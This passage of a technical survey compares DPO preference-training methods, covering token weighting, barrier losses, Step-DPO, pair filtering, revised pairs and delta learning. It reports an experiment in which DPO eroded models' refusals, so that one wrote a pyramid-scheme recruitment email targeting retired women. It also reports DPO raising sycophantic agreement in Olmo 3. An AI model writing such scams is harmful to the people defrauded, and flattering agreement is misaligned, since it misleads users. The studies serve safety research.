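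No GAW-PO weight is above 0.73, so the method weakens the push against every token in the dispreferred response. To test whether the choice of tokens matters, Dutulescu and colleagues gave every dispreferred token the average weight of 0.489, which makes the loss the same as DPO-Shift with f = 0.489. At β = 0.002, this control averaged 45.7, and random weights averaged 44.5. Most of the protection against collapse therefore came from a weaker push overall, and the gradient scores added another 2.1 points.

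More than half of those 2.1 points came from HumanEval+, a set of programming problems, where GAW-PO scored 75.4 and uniform weights scored 62.4. On the other ten benchmarks, the average advantage was about one point. HumanEval+ scores also seem sensitive to small changes in the method. A version that compared tokens with two average preferred gradients for the dataset instead of one scored 63.0, while versions with four and eight scored about 75.6.

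The gradient scores provide better information, but computing them took about 63 hours of processor time on Nvidia H200 chips, compared with about 40 for a full training run. The scores can be reused for many runs on the same dataset, but they reflect the model before DPO and may become outdated as its gradients change.

TIS-DPO instead uses extra models to set each token's weight. In the version that Dutulescu and colleagues tested, one model learns from the normal preference labels and another from reversed labels, and the weight depends on the gap between the probabilities the two models assign to the token. This version averaged 41.3, only 0.3 above DPO at the same learning rate.

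### Restoring shared tokens

A mask can stop DPO from damaging shared tokens, but it cannot improve them. If the model was already unsure of a correct token in the shared opening, DPO leaves it unsure because the two gradients cancel. Fodeh and colleagues address this with TAB-PO, published in March 2026 for structured records that differ in a few labels. They keep the DPO loss with equal token weights and add a term they call a barrier:

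barrier = λ · average of −log p_t over the preferred tokens with p_t < τ,

where p_t is the model's current probability for the token. In their standard setting, τ is 0.87 and both λ and β are 0.5.

The barrier is an ordinary fine-tuning loss applied only to tokens with probability below 0.87. It can act on any such token in the preferred response, before or after the difference. It doesn't act on a shared token with probability 0.9 until that probability drops below the threshold. It acts immediately on a token with probability 0.5, and in the toy model such uncertain tokens can lose the most probability.

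The barrier matters more as training proceeds. Suppose ten tokens are below the threshold, so the barrier pushes each one with a weight of 0.5/10 = 0.05. DPO's own weight on every token starts at 0.25 and falls to about 0.003 once the margin reaches 10. At that point the barrier pushes the uncertain tokens about 15 times as hard as DPO does, so the last part of training is mostly supervised fine-tuning on those tokens.

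Fodeh and colleagues tested TAB-PO with six Llama and Qwen models on their dataset of messages between patients and clinicians, and on SciERC, a dataset of scientific text. TAB-PO beat the best of six other preference losses in 39 of 42 comparisons. The next table gives F1 scores for the Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The first two columns are for the messages and the last two are for the scientific text. Coreference means linking different mentions of the same thing.

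| Training | Broad labels | Detailed labels | Relations | Coreference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 75.1 | 69.6 | 38.7 | 27.1 |
| DPO | 74.8 | 70.7 | 39.6 | 31.0 |
| DPO-Positive | 74.9 | 71.1 | 39.8 | 28.5 |
| TAB-PO | 80.5 | 78.1 | 46.7 | 35.1 |
| TAB-PO with token weights | 80.9 | 79.6 | 47.1 | 35.8 |

The method in the last row also gives larger weights to the tokens that determine whether a record is correct. These make up about 20% of the tokens in the clinical records and 13% in the scientific ones, and the researchers could identify them from the record's format without a second model. The weights raised the scores by 0.4 to 1.5 points, much less than the barrier did. No run used the token weights without the barrier, so we can't tell how much they would help alone.

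The comparison also lacks a loss that always adds a likelihood term for the whole preferred response, so more fine-tuning of any kind might explain part of the gain. Two results on the clinical data support this possibility. Raising τ to 0.95, which includes more tokens in the barrier, barely changed the scores, and raising λ to 2 improved all three. Lowering τ to 0.25 reduced the score for broad labels to 61.6, far below that of ordinary DPO. This may be because the formula takes an average, so if only one or two tokens fall below the threshold, each receives a very strong push.

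### Ending the pair at the first wrong step

For reasoning problems, one can change the pair instead of weighting its tokens. A wrong solution often begins with several correct steps. If the correct solution words those steps differently, the gradients from the two versions do not cancel, and DPO trains the model against the correct steps in the wrong solution.

Step-DPO, introduced in 2024, finds the first incorrect step in a wrong solution and keeps the correct steps before it. It then compares a correct and an incorrect continuation of those steps. The correct steps work like part of the prompt, so training does not penalise them. The comparison also leaves out the later steps of the wrong solution, which may contain sound reasoning based on a wrong number.

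This requires no token weights, but Dutulescu and colleagues point out that someone has to find the error, by hand or with a strong language model as judge, and then sample new continuations. The two continuations can also be nearly identical. Suppose one step reads "3 × 4 = 12, so the total is above 10 euros" and the other has 14 in place of 12. The words after the number are the same in both steps but follow different contexts, and DPO can lower their probability, as it can in a full response.

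## Whether to remove similar pairs or create them on purpose

Step-DPO changes pairs that have already been collected. Developers can also choose which pairs to collect and which to leave out, and the experimental results on this choice seem to conflict. Razin and colleagues removed pairs whose responses were too similar, which stopped DPO from making two models less safe. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues deliberately created similar pairs and got their largest gain from them.

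### Training a model to refuse

Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most dangerous requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and used DPO to make them refuse more often. The prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. A refusal always counted as better than a non-refusal. If both responses had the same label, a reward model chose between them.

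For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. One prompt asked for an email that would recruit retired women into a pyramid scheme. Llama declined to write such an email in the preferred response and declined to help with a pyramid scheme in the dispreferred one. Both responses made the same offer of other help, but after DPO the model wrote the email.

On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on held-out prompts. Nothing in this training rewarded helpfulness, so the drop was not the loss of safety that sometimes comes with making a model more helpful. The reward model's ranking of refusals did not cause it either, since choosing at random between responses with the same label gave similar results.

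The team tried three remedies: adding a supervised fine-tuning term for the preferred response, replacing the model's own responses with SORRY-Bench responses that various other models had written and people had labelled, and keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores, which are the pairs least similar in the model's own representations. All three prevented the drop in refusals, and filtering raised the refusal rate more than the supervised term did. The table shows how the average log-probability of the preferred responses changed.

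| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO with a supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO on human-labelled responses | +54.6 | +24.9 |
| DPO on the filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 |

After filtering, the preferred refusals still lost a great deal of probability, yet the models refused more often. Likelihood displacement therefore continued, but the filter seems to have changed where the probability went, much as in the experiments with single tokens. If a model learns to prefer a refusal to a harmful answer, the update pushes against the harmful answer, and probability lost by one refusal can move to refusals worded differently. If it learns to prefer one refusal to another, the update also pushes against refusing. The supervised term greatly raised the probability of the exact refusals in the data but increased refusals overall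 by less than the filter did. Choosing between the two remedies by log π(y_w) would therefore have favored the less effective one.

Pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tended to have lower scores than pairs with two of the same kind. Razin and colleagues also trained on only the pairs with two refusals and, separately, on only the pairs with two non-refusals. In both cases the refusal rate dropped as it had with the full dataset. These runs link the drop to pairs of the same kind more directly than the scores do. They also suggest a simpler filter. The judge had already labelled every response, so a developer could remove the pairs with matching labels without computing embeddings. The main comparison does not include this filter. It also does not include training on a random 5% of the pairs, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from less training.

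Removing similar pairs discards most of the data. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept. Discarding 85% of a refusal dataset may do little harm because the remaining pairs all train the same behavior, whereas each pair in a general dataset may train a different one. The team did not test the filter on general instruction following, and they point out that DPO often improves models there, which suggests that displacement is often benign in that setting.

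A filter that keeps only the lowest-scoring pairs would also discard almost every pair made by deliberately changing one word, including those in which that word corrects a serious mistake. The two responses have nearly the same average hidden embedding, so their length-normalized score is close to zero. That is near the top of the scale, because the score cannot be positive when the two averages have the same norm.

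### Revising a response instead of replacing it

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues argue that small differences make a preference easier to learn. Two answers written independently may differ in length, tone, layout and order as well as in correctness, and the label does not show which difference mattered. If the answers differ in fewer ways, the model has fewer irrelevant differences to learn from.

In Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR), a stronger model revises a response from the model being trained to make it clearer, more correct and more engaging, while changing as little as possible. The revision becomes the preferred response and the original the dispreferred one. In one example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote that two of the five restaurants in a table were in Paris. GPT-4 Turbo corrected the number to three, kept the outline of the answer, and reworded several sentences.

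"Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions: Addressing Underspecification in Alignment" compares CLAIR with three other ways to make pairs, using the same 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts for each. In the table, shared vocabulary is the number of distinct tokens that occur in both responses, divided by the number that occur in either.

| Dataset | Source of the two responses | Shared vocabulary | Edit distance in characters |
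|---|---|---|---|
| Revised (CLAIR) | Llama's response and GPT-4 Turbo's revision of it | 43% | 1,108 |
| On-policy | Two Llama responses, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge | 39% | 1,258 |
| Off-policy | Two responses from other models, already judged | 18% | 1,203 |
| Stronger preferred | Llama's response and a new one from GPT-4 Turbo | 24% | 1,607 |

The revised pairs were the most similar by both measures, but they still had an edit distance of 1,108 characters, or nearly 200 English words. Two separate responses from Llama differed by only 14% more. The experiment therefore tests moderately similar pairs and has little bearing on pairs that differ in one word.

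Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained for 18 passes through each dataset. The next table shows its largest gain on each version of MixEval-Hard, in percentage points, with DPO and with APO-zero, the loss that has a separate term for each response. Before this training, the model scored 41.45% on the June version and 40.5% on the August version.

| Dataset | DPO, June | APO-zero, June | DPO, August | APO-zero, August |
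|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised (CLAIR) | +0.55 | +7.65 | +5.05 | +5.95 |
| On-policy | +4.00 | +4.65 | +5.20 | +5.35 |
| Off-policy | +1.10 | +0.80 | +4.30 | +4.65 |
| Stronger preferred | −5.00 | −1.70 | −3.10 | −4.85 |

The gain of 7.65 points closed 45% of the gap to GPT-4 Turbo, but it is inflated because it comes from the best of 18 checkpoints, selected using the test questions. The average gain across the checkpoints was 2.93 points.

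Under DPO, revised pairs did much worse than ordinary on-policy pairs on the June questions and about equally well on the August ones. They had an advantage only with APO-zero, and its size depended heavily on the questions. APO-zero's best checkpoint beat DPO's by 7.1 points in June and by 0.9 in August. Averaged over all checkpoints, APO-zero led by 4.6 and 1.6 points, so the direction of the result is better supported than its size. On AlpacaEval 2, APO-down gained 7.6 points with on-policy pairs, while APO-zero gained 5.1 with revised pairs.

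The "stronger preferred" dataset is the most useful comparison for judging the effect of contrast, because it has the same kind of dispreferred response as the revised dataset and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the preferred text in both. DPO produced a worse model with the new answers in the "stronger preferred" dataset than with the revisions, by 5.6 points in June and 8.2 in August. Worse preferred responses can't explain this gap, because the new answers worked better than the revisions when the model was trained to imitate the preferred responses through supervised fine-tuning. The average changes there were +0.5 and +2.7 points with the new answers, compared with −0.9 and +0.9 with the revisions. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues conclude that the new answers did harm under DPO because they differed from Llama's in too many irrelevant ways.

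On held-out pairs, the log-probabilities changed in much the same way for the revised and "stronger preferred" datasets, even though training on one improved the model under APO-zero and training on the other made it worse.

These results are compatible with the refusal experiment. Both datasets contain similar responses, but only the revised pairs differ in a way that teaches the model what the developer wants. A reviser changes a response for a reason, so the changes largely explain why one version is preferred. When two refusals are both acceptable, the label gives almost no information about safety, but DPO still increases the margin between them.

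### Better responses or a wider gap

Making the responses in a pair more different often also makes the preferred one better. For example, if developers sample many responses and pair the best with the worst, a larger sample widens the gap between them but also improves the best one. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these two effects in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*

They derive a formula for the model that minimises the DPO loss on a given dataset:

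π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · (π_w(y)/π_l(y))^(1/β).

Here π_w(y) is the probability that y occurs as a preferred response in the data, and π_l(y) the probability that it occurs as a dispreferred one. If the two distributions are identical, the ratio is always 1 and DPO has nothing to learn. But a small difference can have a large effect. At β = 0.1 the exponent is 10, so a response that is 20% more common among the preferred responses than among the dispreferred ones becomes about six times as likely, compared with one equally common in both groups.

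The formula describes the end of training, not how long a model takes to reach it. Its proof also assumes that the two responses in a pair are independent draws, which does not hold for a response and its revision. Another of the paper's theorems states that a DPO step does not change the probability of a response that cannot occur in the data. The single-token experiments contradict this, because tokens outside the pair gained probability.

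For their main experiment, Pan and colleagues scored UltraFeedback responses with a reward model and built datasets with specific levels of quality. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1, and averaged three runs for each result. The table shows how each change affected the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

| Change | Size of the change in reward points | Gain in win rate | Gain per reward point |
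|---|---|---|---|
| Better preferred responses, large gap throughout | 2.2 | +8.7 | 4.0 |
| Better preferred responses, small gap throughout | 3.0 | +7.1 | 2.3 |
| Wider gap, same preferred responses (better set) | 1.6 | +1.4 | 0.9 |
| Wider gap, same preferred responses (weaker set) | 3.2 | +0.8 | 0.3 |

Raising the preferred response's reward by one point improved results several times as much as widening the gap by one point. A second set of runs showed the same pattern. When the dispreferred responses were the worst available, using better preferred responses raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the preferred responses were the best available, switching the dispreferred ones from the worst to the second-best lowered the win rate only to 33.6%. This narrowest pairing scored lowest of the four on four of the five benchmarks, so contrast had some effect, but the differences were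 mostly small.

The gap in these experiments is the difference between two reward scores, which does not reliably track how similar the wording is. Two mediocre essays with nothing in common can have the same score, while a one-digit change to a calculation can greatly alter its score. So although the results suggest that developers do not need to search for terrible dispreferred responses, they do not show that DPO learns well from nearly identical text.

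The source of the dispreferred responses mattered more than their quality. Mixing in 10% on-policy dispreferred responses raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% when the preferred responses were good, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor. The larger gain fits Ren and Sutherland's explanation that DPO does less harm when the dispreferred response is already fairly likely under the model.

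In the extreme case, the preferred responses stay fixed and every dispreferred response is sampled from the model as it trains. Pan and colleagues show that for small β, this version of DPO is approximately supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. On UltraFeedback it reached a win rate of 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for supervised fine-tuning. The shrinking gap between the responses does little harm here because the push away from the model's own responses averages out to nearly zero.

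### Learning from two weak models

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) put more emphasis on the difference in quality between the two responses. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, they propose that a model can learn from pairs in which both responses are worse than its own, as long as one is better than the other.

Their simplest test counted bold headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote about 5.9 per answer. After supervised fine-tuning on answers with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO on pairs in which three headings were preferred to two, it wrote 81.1, turning almost every word into a heading. Reversing the preference brought the number down to 1.1, and training on pairs in which both answers had three headings left it almost unchanged at 6.1.

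The model thus learned a direction from a difference of a single heading, and DPO pushed it far beyond both examples. This supports the argument for small, targeted differences, but it also shows a danger, since the better response in a pair does not limit how far the model moves.

At a larger scale, Geng and colleagues started from the same Tülu-3-8B-SFT model that Pan and colleagues used. They paired responses from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with responses from the 1.5-billion-parameter version, and always treated the larger model's response as the better one. GPT-4o also picked the larger model's response in 80.5% of the pairs. DPO on these pairs raised the average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. DPO on the original Tülu 3 preference data, which used responses from much larger models and GPT-4o as the judge, raised it to 63.0.

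They then formed all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Results improved as the gap in quality grew, up to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, and then levelled off. Two datasets left the model worse than before DPO. Both took their preferred responses from the largest Qwen model, and the dispreferred responses came from the 32-billion-parameter model in one and the 14-billion-parameter model in the other. The log-probabilities of both preferred and dispreferred responses fell during these runs.

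Geng and colleagues suspect that this fall is especially harmful when both responses are much better than the model's own, because DPO then suppresses good behaviour. The other results support this suspicion. Pairing the 32-billion-parameter model with the 14-billion one did not push the score below its starting point, so a small difference in model size was not enough to cause damage. Geng and colleagues leave open which properties of a pair matter besides the size of the gap.

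The two papers disagree less about the preferred response than their titles suggest. Geng and colleagues also found that better preferred responses helped, but only until those responses were about as good as the trained model's own. The choice of benchmark also matters. Between their weakest and strongest Qwen recipes, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 15.8% to 36.1%, while the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose only from 67.4 to 69.4. Pan and colleagues base their main comparison on AlpacaEval 2, where the data make the largest difference.

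### The same gap with different mistakes

Geng and colleagues also prove a theorem that helps to separate responses of similar quality from responses that resemble each other. A student and two teachers answer yes-or-no questions, and each of them is a simple linear classifier. Training makes the student prefer the better teacher's answers to the worse teacher's. Let α_0, α_c and α_r be the cosines between the ideal parameters and those of the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. A higher cosine means a more accurate classifier. With suitable settings, the student very probably improves if

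(α_c − α_r)(1 − α_0²) > α_0 · (e_0 · e_Δ).

The vector e_0 is the part of the student's normalized parameters perpendicular to the ideal, which represents the student's errors. The vector e_Δ is the difference between the two teachers' errors, measured the same way. The left side is the useful signal, and the right side is interference from errors unrelated to the gap in quality.

Suppose the student has a cosine of 0.8 and the teachers have 0.62 and 0.60. The table compares teachers with unrelated errors to teachers that make the same kind of errors, using the typical size of a random inner product in 10,000 dimensions.

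| | Unrelated errors | Errors in the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Useful signal | 0.0072 | 0.0072 |
| Typical interference | 0.0054 | 0.00007 |
| Questions on which the teachers disagree | 38% | 0.8% |

The gap in quality is the same in both columns. When the teachers' errors are unrelated, the interference is nearly as large as the signal, so an unlucky student may get worse. When the teachers share their errors, subtracting one from the other removes nearly all the interference, which is the aim of a careful revision. But these teachers seldom disagree, and the student learns nothing when they agree, so similar pairs in this model give a cleaner signal but take much longer to learn from.

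The classifier has only two possible answers, so it leaves out the main danger of DPO, a shift of probability to a third response.

### Wide contrasts in open models

Developers of recent open models have chosen pairs with a large gap in quality. The DPO stage of Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, uses delta learning, which pairs good responses with much worse ones. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the team did this because further fine-tuning on the available good responses no longer helped. For one part of the data, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred responses and Qwen3-0.6B the dispreferred ones.

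Such a wide contrast can also teach unwanted habits. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model wrongly agrees with users at each stage of training. The rate more than doubled after DPO. Training only on the pairs from the large and small Qwen models led to a higher rate than training on pairs that a GPT model had judged. Two models so far apart in size differ in many ways besides correctness, and a model trained with DPO can learn any of those differences. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used revisions to try to avoid this problem.

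A drop in accuracy after DPO can have causes other than the pairs. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes using Olmo 3's preference data to train a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its sub-networks. Plain DPO made the model less accurate than it had been after fine-tuning, but the same recipe caused no such loss in a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. After the developers switched off the mechanisms that spread work evenly across the sub-networks, DPO improved the model's helpfulness and preserved its reasoning.

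### Using close pairs without the DPO loss

Developers can also keep a doubtful pair but reduce its influence. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* does this by weakening the gradient for pairs whose preference is uncertain. That would suit a pair of equally good refusals better than a pair in which one response clearly corrects the other, because only the refusals leave doubt about which response is better.

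*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) goes further and replaces the loss. Its method, Comparison-based Preference Optimization (ComPO), first uses the reference model to divide the dataset. A pair counts as "noisy" if the log-probabilities of its two responses differ by at most 3, meaning neither response is more than about 20 times as likely as the other. Ordinary DPO trains on the remaining pairs, and ComPO then trains on the noisy ones.

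ComPO makes between 1,600 and 1,800 small random changes to the model's output layer, one at a time. A change succeeds if it makes the preferred responses in a batch more likely on average and the dispreferred ones less likely. The method adds the successful changes, subtracts the failed ones, and sets very small entries of the result to zero. It takes a step in the resulting direction only if more than 20% of the changes succeeded.

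In ComPO, a small random change succeeds if it has a positive component along g_w and a negative one along g_l, with both gradients computed for the output layer and averaged over the batch. If the angle between the two gradients is φ degrees, the chance of success is φ/360. The successful changes are centred on the direction g_w/|g_w| − g_l/|g_l|. Apart from sampling noise and the removal of small entries, ComPO therefore follows the normalized gradients that Yuan and colleagues proposed, and it protects the preferred response in the same way.

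ComPO has the same weakness. When the gradients are perpendicular, 25% of the changes succeed. At a cosine of 0.95, the angle is only 18° and about 5% succeed. Reaching the 20% threshold requires an angle of at least 72°, or a cosine below 0.31. For a batch of nearly identical responses with closely aligned gradients, ComPO would usually leave the model unchanged, which protects the preferred response but teaches the model nothing.

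The convergence theorem for ComPO does not cover such pairs, so the evidence for it comes from its experiments. The theorem assumes a smooth objective that improves exactly when a change succeeds. A change that makes both responses more likely does not succeed, and neither does its opposite, so the objective would have to be flat in that direction. If g_w and g_l are not parallel, such directions fill a whole region, and an objective that is flat in all of them has zero gradient.

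Chen and colleagues trained four models on UltraFeedback. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model | DPO on all pairs | DPO without the noisy pairs | With ComPO added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Base | 9.7% | 9.4% | 11.7% |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 24.1% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| Llama-3-8B Base | 4.1% | 4.3% | 5.4% |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 32.6% | 32.9% | 35.8% |

Removing the noisy pairs had almost no effect, as one would expect if closeness in probability does not by itself align the gradients. Chen and colleagues grant that the difference in log-probability is an imperfect measure of how ambiguous a pair is. This result does not conflict with that of Razin and colleagues, because they removed pairs that were similar in a different way.

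Adding ComPO raised the win rate for every model by 1 to 3 points. Results on other benchmarks were less consistent. For Mistral-7B Instruct, ComPO raised the MT-Bench score from 5.73 to 7.69 but lowered the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, from 14.2% to 10.5%. The procedure also requires a lot of computing power, with each run using 30 Nvidia A40 processors.

The updates measured on a single pair were small. In three trials with Llama-3-8B Instruct at the larger of two step sizes, the log-probability of the preferred response rose by 0.008 to 0.033, and that of the dispreferred response fell by about 0.11. Both moved in the intended direction, but the preferred response became at most about 3% more likely.
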